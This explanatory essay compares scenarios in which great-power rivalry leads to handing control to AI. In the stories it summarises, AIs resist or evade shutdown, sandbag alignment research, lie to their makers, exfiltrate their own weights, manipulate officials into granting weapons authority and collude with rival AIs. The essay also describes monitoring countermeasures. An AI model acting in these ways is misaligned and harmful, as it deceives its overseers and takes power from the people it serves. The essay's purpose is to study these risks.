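# Stories in which a crisis between great powers leads to a rapid handover to AI

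## What the stories are and the terms they use

Since about 2021, writers on artificial intelligence have published several detailed stories in which governments and companies give AI systems command of weapons, factories and policy. The United States, China or their leading companies do this voluntarily, within months or a few years, because each fears losing to a rival. The best known are AI 2027, which a small group of forecasters published in April 2025, and the Production Web, the AI researcher Andrew Critch's story of automated companies that outgrow human control.

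### Stories, forecasts and warnings

A scenario narrative describes an invented future as a chain of events, with dates, actors and motives, to show how each event would lead to the next. A forecast, such as "There is a 30 per cent chance that AI will do most AI research by the end of 2028", is shorter and easier to check. It gives a probability, and in 2029 anyone can look up whether the event happened. AI 2027 was published with forecasts of when AI will automate AI research and how fast progress will then go, but its story has two endings that cannot both happen, so nobody can score it as a single prediction.

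A warning is a claim that harm will follow if people carry on as they are. AI 2027 comes with several warnings, including one that a race between countries will lead to corner-cutting on safety. A recommendation is a statement of what someone should do. For example, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called in November for an American alternative to cheap Chinese AI models.

Readers mix these up and misjudge the stories as a result. For example, the gentler ending of AI 2027, in which the leading project slows down, can be mistaken for advice. In that ending, a committee of company leaders and officials gains power over the future of humanity, and AI 2027 lists that kind of concentration of power among the dangers. It is also a mistake to dismiss a story because its dates slip. A missed date makes the forecast wrong, but it doesn't disprove the causal claim underneath, such as the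 claim that a government a few months ahead of its rival would keep using an AI it had reason to distrust. That claim needs its own evidence.

### Five terms

A *misaligned AI* is an AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended. In AI 2027, an AI at the fictional company OpenBrain lies to its makers about the results of research that could have exposed its goals. A misaligned AI can appear to work well. OpenBrain's does brilliantly on tests, which is one reason the US government wants it.

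*Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained AI, and whoever copies them has the AI. When China steals OpenBrain's weights in the story, it gets the leading American model without training it. Some real companies publish their weights for anyone to download ("open-weight" models) and cannot recall them afterward. The House Homeland Security Committee said that removing the safeguards from one recent Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

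*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In AI 2027 it takes less than a year, as AI systems match human experts in early 2027 and vastly surpass them by December. AI 2027 tracks takeoff with a multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. The multiplier is 4 when AI outdoes the best human programmers, 25 when it outdoes the best human AI researchers, and 2,000 by the end.

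The multiplier explains much of the fear in these stories, because it makes a lag that would ordinarily hardly matter start to look like defeat. At a multiplier of 25, a year of progress at the old pace takes about two weeks. If the leader keeps that up for three months, it makes about six years of progress at the old pace, and a competitor three months behind is now behind by that much.

A *multipolar* world has several powerful AI systems, firms or states, none of which dominates the rest. An economy in which a dozen companies each ran AI managers of about equal skill would be multipolar. So would a standoff between an American and a Chinese system of similar strength.

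*Human in the loop* means that a person must approve an AI's action before the AI carries it out. For example, a missile battery has a human in the loop if it tracks a target by itself but cannot launch until an officer presses a key.

### Handover, and the degrees of delegation below it

A *handover* happens when people in charge willingly give AI systems so much authority to decide and act that it is hard to take back.

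The terms "willingly" and "hard to take back" are the most difficult to define. A general who would rather wait, but hands over authority because he believes the other side won't wait, still acts willingly in this sense, because he could refuse. So does a president whose advisers, human or AI, have misled her, though the word fits her case less well. A government can always revoke the AI's authority on paper, but the consequences may be too severe for it ever to do so if the crews who used to do the work have left, the factories run on schedules that only the AI understands, and a rival would pull ahead during the changeover.

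*Delegation* means giving an AI one task or one class of decisions, with or without human approval of each act. It is smaller than a handover, which would probably consist of many delegations, few of which would seem like giving up control at the time. There are four degrees of delegation, and air defence has examples of each.

1. **The AI advises.** Software follows the aircraft and missiles on the radar, ranks them by threat and suggests which to shoot down. Officers make the decision and give the order themselves.
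2. **The AI acts after approval.** Software matches an interceptor to each incoming missile and prepares the launch. Nothing flies until an officer agrees.
3. **The AI acts without approval.** Officers choose the area and the kinds of target, then switch the system on. It fires when a target appears. They can watch and shut it down.
4. **The AI sets the aims.** Software decides what the defence is for: whether to protect the port or the power station, how many interceptors to save for tomorrow, whether to destroy the launchers on the enemy's territory before they fire again.

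The less time there is to act, the less difference it makes whether software needs human approval first. Suppose forty missiles come in low over the sea at 300 metres a second and the radar picks them up 30 kilometres out. They will arrive in 100 seconds, so an officer who has to approve every shot gets two and a half seconds for each, which is long enough to press a key but too short to form an opinion. There is still formally a human in the loop, but the officer can only approve whatever the software proposes or let missiles through.

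Letting an AI choose the aims is a bigger step than it may look from the list. An air defence system that fires by itself can make terrible mistakes about targets, but only within limits that officers set. When an AI chooses between the port and the power station, it makes a choice that people ordinarily expect a commander or a minister to answer for.

None of the four degrees amounts to a handover by itself. For decades, warships have carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, but their crews can turn the automatic mode off. Even the use of AI only for advice can come close to a handover. A minister who always follows an AI's advice, and no longer employs anyone able to check it, has very little real authority despite keeping all of the formal authority.

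These distinctions already matter in diplomacy. In November 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed at a meeting in Shenzhen to keep people involved in military uses of AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described the agreement in two slightly different ways, saying first that humans should be involved in "any" military decision AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

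Automatic fire against incoming missiles would seem to break the agreement under the broader wording, but probably not under the narrower one, since shooting down a missile is hardly a major action. A strike on the launchers might be one. "Involved" also doesn't have to mean "approves each act", since an officer who switches the system on in the morning is involved. The agreement has some value as a political signal, but on Bessent's account it leaves a lot of room for delegation.

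### Seizures and coups

Two other ways of losing control to AI are both often called "AI takeover", but they differ from a handover. An AI *seizes* power when it takes control that nobody in charge gave it, for example by breaking into a military network. In a *coup by people using AI*, a small group uses AI to take power it has no right to. Misalignment plays no part in such a coup, because the AI does exactly what its users want.

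One story can contain more than one of these. The race ending of AI 2027, in which OpenBrain keeps using its suspect AI, begins as a handover. The government spreads the AI through the military and among policymakers, then has it build robots rapidly. Once there are enough robots, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon. This is a seizure, though the AI already holds most of the power by then. The slowdown ending is closer to a coup because the AI is loyal to a handful of people, although some of them already held high office and they mostly use their power well.

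The order of events in the race ending affects which sceptical arguments apply to it. Showing that an AI could never break into a well-guarded command network is a good argument against seizure, but not against handover, in which the network's owner gives the AI access. The remedies differ too, since better security would not stop a president from ordering a handover. An AI that reliably obeys would not seize power, but it would be very useful to a person plotting to do so.

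### The United States and China in late 2026

When OpenBrain has to choose between racing and slowing down, China is a few months behind. The real gap in late 2026 is about the same. American companies make the strongest models, with Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-6 families among the leaders. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of ability, found that from 2023 to roughly the end of 2025 every model at the frontier was American and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. It later estimated that the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

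Single releases make the gap look smaller or larger from month to month. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September. In early December its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 11 to 12 points below the top closed models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

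The evidence on cyberattack, the skill that worries Washington most, is mixed. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent in British and American tests, against an average of 76.2 for the top American models. By November the House Homeland Security Committee had concluded that China was no longer safely six months behind in this field. Its main evidence was a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. An American developer said in September that this model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A five-month lag is close to six, and the larger change is that Zhipu published the model's weights.

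JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes chips as the United States' clearest advantage over China, and energy as an area where China leads. It also describes a Chinese strategy of using good-enough AI across the whole economy. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese developers obtained them through smugglers or by renting them in data centres abroad.

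Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, data centres that use advanced American chips to provide significant computing power to Chinese companies need a licence, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. American AI companies have meanwhile been clamping down on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated in October that the gap, which they put at three to six months, could grow to nine if distillation became impossible. That estimate comes from internal discussions and was relayed by a newsletter that summarises press reports (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*), so it is best treated as a rough guess by well-informed people.

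The two governments are also talking. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). When the presidents met again in November, a trade truce was holding, though not very firmly. This rivalry is some way short of a great-power crisis, meaning a war, a blockade or an acute confrontation between major states. The stories depend on what such a crisis, or the fear of one, would make people do with AI systems they do not fully trust. Which steps would have to happen for a crisis to end in a handover, and how likely is each?

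## The main stories compared

To find those steps, it helps to know what happens in each story, who wrote it and why. Most of the writers belong to a small circle of people who worry about AI, and some helped with each other's work. Several stories can therefore share a step that their writers didn't think of independently.

### AI 2027

Five people wrote *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland tops the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting project at RAND, a policy research institute. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was a computer science student at Harvard. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the others' material to make it more fun to read. Kokotajlo had written a rougher scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He got many things wrong in it but foresaw sweeping American controls on chip exports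 and training runs costing $100 million.

The five wrote one period at a time, each following from the last, until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and did it again. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, games in which people play governments, companies or AIs in an invented crisis. They say they aimed for predictive accuracy and didn't steer toward any particular ending. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible to them, and added the slowdown ending later because they also wanted to show how things might go better.

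This method is good at exposing holes in a plot, because a player who has to choose the president's next move can't just talk vaguely about escalation. It is weaker evidence about what a real president would do, because it shows only what the players think a president would do. The authors thought the leap in AI ability that takes up 2027 in the story could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AI of this kind, and that their median estimates had been somewhat later.

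In the race ending, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 in February 2027. The United States answers with cyberattacks, which do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. By August the White House has asked the Pentagon for a last-resort plan to attack Chinese data centres physically. In September an older AI at OpenBrain finds signs that the newest one, Agent-4, is sabotaging safety research. The Chinese company DeepCent is two months behind, and in October a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. China's leader, frightened by the American lead and by the evidence of misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, but the American president turns them down.

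In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the American armed forces that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons and to prepare for a nuclear first strike. The generals dislike taking humans out of the loop but do it anyway. In Beijing, China's AIs make the same case about the United States. Both countries set up special economic zones, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the two sides make peace under a treaty that their AIs have designed to benefit themselves, and in mid-2030 the AI that enforces it kills almost everyone.

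According to the story, people probably had their last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, before the generals gave up anything. By then Agent-5 was running much of OpenBrain and advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders, who talked to it for hours a day. The handover of weapons makes the ending more certain, but in the story people lose control mainly because of this advice.

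### The 2026 scenario

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a variation on *AI 2027* published by the same group, the AI Futures Project. Its author, who signs as Steven, wrote it during a training programme for AI safety researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland were heavily involved in choosing the events.

The scenario's two main changes are that OpenBrain now has two American competitors only a month behind and that Agent-4 fights back when people try to shut it down. Steven thought this level of competition was closer to the real state of the industry at the start of 2026. He also assumed that AI is slightly easier to align, that the US government is somewhat more competent and that AIs are better at manipulating people. The dates stay the same so that readers can see what the changes do.

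Agent-4 expects trouble and secretly helps Chinese hackers steal it. Inside DeepCent, it allies with China's leading AI. In the United States, official tests find Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, and the president orders OpenBrain to shut it down. China freezes its copies too, but Agent-4 has already sent others abroad. On 5 November 2027 it leaks its own weights onto the internet and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, offering to protect them from American domination. The United States threatens sanctions against any government that accepts. Washington also offers to share 15 per cent of its AI computing among countries that let American inspectors into their data centres. More than a dozen governments, including those of Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, reject the inspections and start using Agent-4 for minor tasks.

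Agent-4 makes criminals and terrorists more dangerous, then helps governments fight them. Agent-4 and its Chinese AI ally also spread anti-American propaganda until war looks close, and many countries let Agent-4 aim their drone swarms and cruise missiles. On 4 December, Iranian drones hit an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that continued American AI development could justify a nuclear response. The United States retaliates against Iran but goes no further. The two AIs, which had estimated only a 10 per cent chance of taking over the world, settle for a deal that secretly gives them three-quarters of outer space.

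Kokotajlo commented that the upheaval felt a bit too fast and the treaty a bit too optimistic, but he took both seriously because similar things happen often in his group's tabletop exercises. The speed is hard to believe. Governments go from using AI for minor tasks to using it for missile targeting in a few weeks, whereas in *AI 2027* bureaucracy and procurement rules slow the Pentagon down even when it is eager to use OpenBrain's models. Software that anyone can download would get around some procurement rules, but somebody would still have to connect it to the missiles.

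The shutdown is more instructive because it suggests that fear of falling behind is most dangerous in the states that are furthest behind. The two governments with the most to lose in the race both stop using Agent-4, and they can do so because each has another strong AI. The countries that adopt Agent-4 have nothing comparable. If so, persuading Washington and Beijing to be careful would not be enough.

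### The Production Web and Flash War

Andrew Critch told both of these stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), with comments and ideas from Thomas Krendl Gilbert. Critch was writing for people who study whether AI could wipe out humanity, especially AI researchers. He thought they gave too little technical attention to disasters for which no single AI, company or person is responsible.

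The term *robust agent-agnostic process* in Critch's title means a social process that continues whichever people, firms or machines carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. He tells the Production Web story four times, changing who does what, to show that an economy could head for disaster in the same way.

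In version 1a, companies adopt software that manages their staff and makes business decisions, and firms that keep human managers fall behind. Within a few years the most automated companies, in industries such as construction and robotics, trade mainly with one another and employ almost nobody. They sell people huge quantities of cheap goods, so it is hard to convince a court that they do harm. Once the companies stop using ordinary money, governments lose track of what they are doing. Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, but by then people depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humanity dies out.

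In version 1b, companies automate engineers before managers, and the story ends the same way. In 1c, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to relax their rules too or become less important.

Version 1d is much faster. A digital currency company releases free bargaining software, and by day 150 automated organisations built on it have deals with almost every major company. They win people over with gifts, including 10,000 free houses a day at first. At the start of the second year, one of these organisations brokers the abolition of nuclear weapons, and armed drones are sent to some heads of state to press them to agree.

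Flash War is a few sentences long. Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In version 1a the machines retaliate by themselves, while in 1b people retaliate because of false information from the machines.

Critch gives no calendar dates and takes no position on how fast a Production Web could form. He claims that the story would end the same way even if the details changed. Telling it four ways illustrates that claim but can't do much to confirm it, because he chose all four endings. The evidence has to come from how real companies and regulators behave under competition.

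### Clymer's two-year takeover

Joshua Clymer is a safety researcher at Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control. His *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025) describes an imagined takeover that begins in early 2025 with AIs that can operate a computer. Their developer uses them to build a far stronger successor, U3, which improves by repeatedly training itself and soon automates the company's research. Employees worry about U3's goals and can't follow its reasoning, but their worries are largely ignored because competition with other companies and countries is so intense. U3 has developed goals of its own, but it goes on acting cooperatively, becomes superintelligent and covertly gains control of the company's computer systems.

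*Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that includes a reading of the U3 story, presents the story as fictional yet plausible. U3 seizes control in secret, but before that, people keep using an AI they have reason to distrust because they are in a race. That earlier part is what makes the story relevant to a handover, and it closely resembles what OpenBrain does with Agent-4.

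### Two stories from outside the AI safety community

*The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five futures, each with two endings. It is for policymakers who want to check whether their plans would work in very different circumstances. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) tell the stories in full in *Advanced AI*. They consulted experts and used morphological analysis, in which planners list the main uncertainties and the ways each could turn out, then combine these into coherent worlds. The five futures differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how many organisations control it.

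In one future, an arms race, the United States runs a secret project with its three leading AI companies, and in 2027 China steals model weights from one of them. In July 2028 China's president proposes a pause on military AI and links it to Chinese action over Taiwan. Washington refuses because nobody could check that China was complying. In the ending called Hot War, China invades Taiwan a month later. By then both sides have largely automated their command structures, so retaliation takes seconds, and commanders leave more decisions to AI as the fighting goes on. Drone swarms sink aircraft carriers within hours, Taiwan's main chip factories burn, and each country strikes the other's data centres. The story ends with the United States warning that it will treat any further attack on its AI infrastructure as a nuclear first strike.

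Another ending, Loss of Control, has no war between states. Companies that adopt superhuman AI outpace the rest, and by 2030 AI systems run whole organisations while human leaders approve their recommendations. In early 2032, drones assassinate dozens of political and business leaders within a day. Most of the AIs turn out to have been only pretending to serve people, and they have agreed to build a joint successor that will rule on behalf of them all. Humanity survives in comfortable enclaves, but its numbers dwindle.

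Neither ending connects a great-power war to an AI takeover. In Hot War the AIs obey their armies, and in Loss of Control they take over without needing a war. Özcan and colleagues also describe crises that slow AI down. In the other ending of the arms race, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan leads to a nuclear standoff, and both powers agree to pause some military AI programmes. In the future called Diplomacy, an AI copies itself out of its company and makes about $140,000, mostly through scams. This alarms governments enough that the United States and China eventually restrict the release of stronger models.

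The other outside story opens *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), an article from Marine Corps University Press that urges military leaders and policymakers to see the contest over superhuman AI as a threat to civilisation rather than an extension of earlier arms races. In the story, OpenAI announces an AI in late 2026 that surpasses the smartest people. China builds its own in 2027, partly by theft, and the US government takes control of OpenAI's. Three years of astonishing progress follow in medicine, spacecraft and defence. The American AI then begs for access to every defence system, insisting that nothing else can stop the Chinese AI from destroying the free world. It gets access on 27 May 2030. Within 12 hours, the Chinese AI judges an attack almost certain and responds. The two systems destroy each other and practically all advanced technology, which leaves nobody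 sure who won and returns humanity to the level of the seventeenth century.

Zweibelson's story has much in common with *AI 2027*. Both include a theft, a race and an American AI that gains command of weapons by describing what a Chinese AI will otherwise do. But in Zweibelson's story, officials don't find evidence of misalignment and continue anyway, and the two AIs never make a deal. The results are terrible, but each AI may simply be defending its country.

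Some of the same steps recur outside the AI safety community, but this is weaker support than it seems. *Advanced AI* came out three months after *AI 2027*, and both include a theft of model weights in 2027 and rival AIs that design a joint successor. The 2026 scenario's acknowledgements list a "Daan Jujin", probably the Daan Juijn of the think tank's study. Zweibelson quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on extinction from AI. The repetition is evidence that these ideas persuade people in other professions, but not that those people reached them independently.

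### The stories side by side

The times in the table are rough. Where possible, they run from the first important delegation to when AI holds most of the authority in question. Clymer's story is not in the table because its AI takes control covertly.

| Story | Crisis | Who hands over | What they hand over | Time taken | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Arms race with theft, cyberattacks and threats, but no shooting war | OpenBrain, then the US and Chinese governments | AI research, policy advice, weapons, planning of factories | About a year, from late 2027 | Extinction in 2030 |
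| 2026 scenario | Near-war that AIs stoke, with one major drone strike | Governments that fear American domination | Cyberdefence, policing, targeting of drones and missiles | About a month | Treaty; AIs get three-quarters of space |
| Production Web, 1a to 1c | None | Companies, and in 1c also banks | Management, engineering, production, finance | Some years | Extinction |
| Production Web, 1d | None | Companies and their customers | Bargaining, construction, farming | A little over a year | Extinction |
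| Flash War | Mutual deterrence | Two governments | Detection of attacks, and in 1a retaliation | Not stated | A war that kills everyone |
| Hot War | Invasion of Taiwan | US and Chinese armed forces | Retaliation, logistics, much of command | About two years | Brink of nuclear war |
| Loss of Control | None between states | Companies and other organisations | Running of whole organisations | One to two years | AI rule, with people in enclaves |
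| Zweibelson | Cold war between AI powers | US government | All defence systems | Three and a half years | Collapse of modern technology |

### What part the crisis plays

In *AI 2027*, the United States and China are hostile but not at war when the generals give up control. The generals change their minds after Agent-5, which wants the authority they are deciding whether to grant, describes Chinese weapons to them. The description could be accurate, because each country arms when its AI tells it that the other is arming. By 2029 both have swarms of insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers. To judge Agent-5's advice in early 2028, the generals would have needed intelligence that didn't depend on Agent-5 or on anything it had built.

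In the 2026 scenario, the AIs go further and help create the emergency. Agent-4 reasons that frightened leaders will give it more power, so it makes crime worse and spreads suspicion of the United States. This gets it control of many missiles. But the plan depends on people's cooperation, and the world war Agent-4 hoped for does not happen because the American president chooses a limited response.

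In Hot War, humans cause the crisis. China's president fears that superhuman AI will soon give America an unbeatable military advantage, so he orders an invasion while he still can. Both armies have automated most of their command before the first landing. The war then pushes them to delegate more, as commanders find that they're too slow for the fighting, but peacetime rivalry accounts for most of the handover. If real armed forces behave like this, it will be too late to start worrying about military delegation once a war begins.

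The disaster in Flash War requires even less. Neither country wants to fight, and neither AI has to be misaligned or even very capable. Each side only has to deter the other with a threat of annihilation and rely on a machine to signal when to carry it out. Critch concludes that better sensors would help, but that the standing threats cause the disaster as much as the malfunction does.

The Production Web has no crisis. Managers adopt the software because their competitors have, and governments treat the companies leniently because their economies are growing. Loss of Control is similar, although rivalry between the United States and China adds urgency.

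A crisis can also work against a handover. The blockade in *Advanced AI* ends in a pause, and the treaty in the 2026 scenario shuts down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing for the first few months. Leaders who have come close to a nuclear war may be more willing to accept limits on AI, at least if they think the other side will keep to them. In these stories, a great-power crisis is neither necessary for a handover nor sure to cause one. It mainly makes delay look dangerous, and whether that helps the AI depends on what the leaders fear.

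### Five steps toward a handover

The stories contain five steps in total. The race ending of *AI 2027* depends on all five, while every other story in the table works without at least one.

1. Fear of a rival keeps a suspect AI in use. This is how OpenBrain comes to keep Agent-4, and Clymer's company treats U3 in the same way. In the 2026 scenario the United States and China shut the suspect AI down, but weaker countries take it in. The executives in Loss of Control brush aside a warning from their own researchers that the AIs are suspiciously well behaved. Flash War and Hot War don't need this step, and neither does Zweibelson. The companies in the Production Web have no particular reason for suspicion when they start.

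2. The crisis comes when AI is able enough to be given command and still has the chips to run on. *AI 2027*, the 2026 scenario and Zweibelson all depend on this timing. It could easily go wrong. In August 2027 of the *AI 2027* story, Chinese hawks want to move against Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes more than 80 per cent of America's AI chips. The hawks in Hot War get their invasion, and the factories burn. Flash War could happen with much weaker AI, while the Production Web and Loss of Control need no crisis.

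3. Armed forces delegate. They do so in *AI 2027*, the 2026 scenario, Hot War, Zweibelson and Flash War, though in version 1b of Flash War they delegate only the job of watching for an attack. The Production Web can do without this step because the companies become indispensable instead.

4. Industry and regulators delegate until reversal is too costly. The Production Web consists almost entirely of this step. In version 1c, governments could shut the companies down only by fighting a civil war against them and everyone who depends on them. *AI 2027* and Loss of Control need the step as well, since their AIs must be able to keep an economy going without people. The purely military stories don't, and the 2026 scenario reaches its settlement before robots have transformed industry.

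5. The rivals' AIs cooperate. This happens in *AI 2027*, the 2026 scenario and Loss of Control, and in version 1d of the Production Web three automated organisations divide up the Earth to avoid a fight. In Flash War and Hot War, each side's systems work against the other's. Zweibelson's two AIs destroy each other within hours. If Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart behaved like that, the generals would still have handed over their weapons, but people would then be caught in a war between two AIs instead of facing a single AI with no rival.

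## Why fear of a rival keeps a suspect AI in use

In the first step, a company finds signs that its best AI is working against it but keeps using that AI. From the outside, this step looks like the hardest to believe. *AI 2027* has the fullest account of how fairly sensible people might end up doing this.

### The vote on Agent-4

In September 2027 in the story, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 do most of OpenBrain's research, and an older model, Agent-3, checks their work. Agent-3 notices that adding random noise to some copies' workings makes them better at alignment research, the study of how to give AIs the intended goals. Noise should make an AI worse, so the copies may have been deliberately doing the research badly, and the noise interfered with that. OpenBrain's probes, which check an AI's internal activity for signs of particular subjects, also detect thoughts of deception and AI takeover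 in copies working on unrelated tasks.

The safety team is also worried because OpenBrain's methods can't reliably detect or remove hostility in models that the team deliberately trained to be hostile. Agent-4's good test results are therefore weak evidence that it isn't hostile, although the team's findings don't show that it is.

The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and use the older Agent-3 to design an AI whose reasoning people can follow, even if it is less capable. In October someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. After the outcry, the White House sets up the committee to oversee OpenBrain. The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that trusting it any further could lead to an AI takeover.

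Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive, since probes often raise false alarms. They add that DeepCent is only two months behind, so a slowdown would give away the American lead unless the United States attacked the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. They consider both far-fetched. The chief executive, who only pretends to be neutral, proposes more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Quick retraining removes the warning signs, and Agent-4 carries on as before, but more carefully.

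The weakness of the evidence was a poor reason for the winning side to refuse a pause, because a pause was the obvious way to get better evidence. The committee also treated Chinese competition as inevitable, though its own government had some control over it and a treaty was more plausible than the committee thought. China had approached American diplomats about arms control in August and got nowhere, and in October it joined the countries calling for a pause.

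### What changes in the slowdown ending

In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, which would take only two members changing their minds. The story attributes the result to public pressure and the members' own fears, so even *AI 2027* doesn't treat a two-month lead as decisive.

OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the shared memory through which the copies communicate, so they have to write to each other in English. Weaker AIs read all the messages and find lies that the copies have to keep up. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside experts, who question old copies of Agent-4 separately about the same research and get contradictory answers. OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read the inner workings of AIs and was hiding this so that it could make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain turns Agent-4 off only after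 this discovery. A fairly modest precaution produced the proof that the committee in the race ending said it lacked.

The replacement, Safer-1, speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. By December the American lead has gone. The president restores it by using emergency powers to shut down five other American AI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent.

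China has nothing like that to fall back on. DeepCent's staff suspect that their AI is misaligned too, but they can't slow down without falling further behind. They choose an alignment method that promises to be quick and to reduce performance only slightly, and it fails. In this ending, fear of a rival still keeps a suspect AI in use, but in China. The leader can be careful if it has plenty of spare chips, but the follower may not be able to.

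The slowdown ending also depends on how quickly alignment can be solved. OpenBrain has an AI with the right goals about three months after the vote. Kokotajlo no longer seems to find that believable. In a July interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he was incredulous that anyone might expect to solve alignment in three months and said it would probably take more than a year. If he is right, a company with a two-month lead can't gain enough time by giving up that lead, and a committee that understood this would have less reason to try.

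### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum μ. Each chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.

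The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. If it isn't safe, there is a disaster and everyone gets 0. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI itself and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

The model's solution is an equilibrium, meaning that no team would want to change its choice if the others kept theirs. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

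| What each team knows | Safety level in equilibrium (never more than 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | *s* = μ / (*ne*) |
| Only its own capability | *s* = *c* / (*ne* − *e* + 1) |
| Everyone's capability | The leader chooses *s* = Δ / *e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team |

Suppose an American team has a capability of 0.7 and a Chinese team has 0.5. Enmity is 0.8, so each side values the other's safe AI at 0.2, and both know all of these numbers. If the Americans choose a safety level of 0.5, their score is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and the Chinese team can win with any safety level below 0.3. Winning that way is worth almost 0.3 to the Chinese team, while letting the Americans win is worth only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the Chinese team cuts its safety and wins.

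The Americans anticipate this and choose a lower safety level. At 0.25 their score is 0.45, and the Chinese team would have to drop its safety level below 0.05 to beat them. Winning that way would be worth no more to the Chinese team than letting the Americans win (0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05). The race therefore settles at 0.25, with a 75 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity were half as strong, the Americans could choose a safety level of 0.5. With the original enmity but a lead of 0.8 or more, they could be completely safe.

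Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information tends to make the race more dangerous. If μ is 1 and neither team knows anybody's capability, both choose 0.625 and the risk is 37.5 per cent. If each knows only its own, the Americans choose about 0.39 and the risk is 61 per cent. In *AI 2027*, the news that DeepCent is two months behind has this effect, because it is the main argument against pausing in both September and October. More competitors also raise the risk. Five teams that knew nobody's capability would choose 0.25 instead of 0.625.

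The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that the teams know exactly how likely a disaster is, whereas OpenBrain's committee is arguing about that. It treats each team as one person, so it has no whistleblowers or 6–4 votes. It also assumes that the teams' capabilities are independent, but DeepCent's AI began as a stolen American one. Finally, the teams in the model can't make binding agreements, though both would want one in the example above. If both could commit to complete safety and the Americans still won, the American payoff would rise from 0.25 to 1 and the Chinese payoff from 0.05 to 0.2.

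### What developers have done

Anthropic made the closest real-life argument to the committee's. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping training while competitors went ahead would help nobody.

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, cited this decision in November when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement also accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. More than a thousand people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signatories were safety researchers and others wanted AI to go faster, so they can't all have had the same objection.

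Anthropic's change of policy is good evidence that competition weakens promises to stop. But a company that drops such a promise could still refuse to take the larger step of running an AI it suspects of plotting against it.

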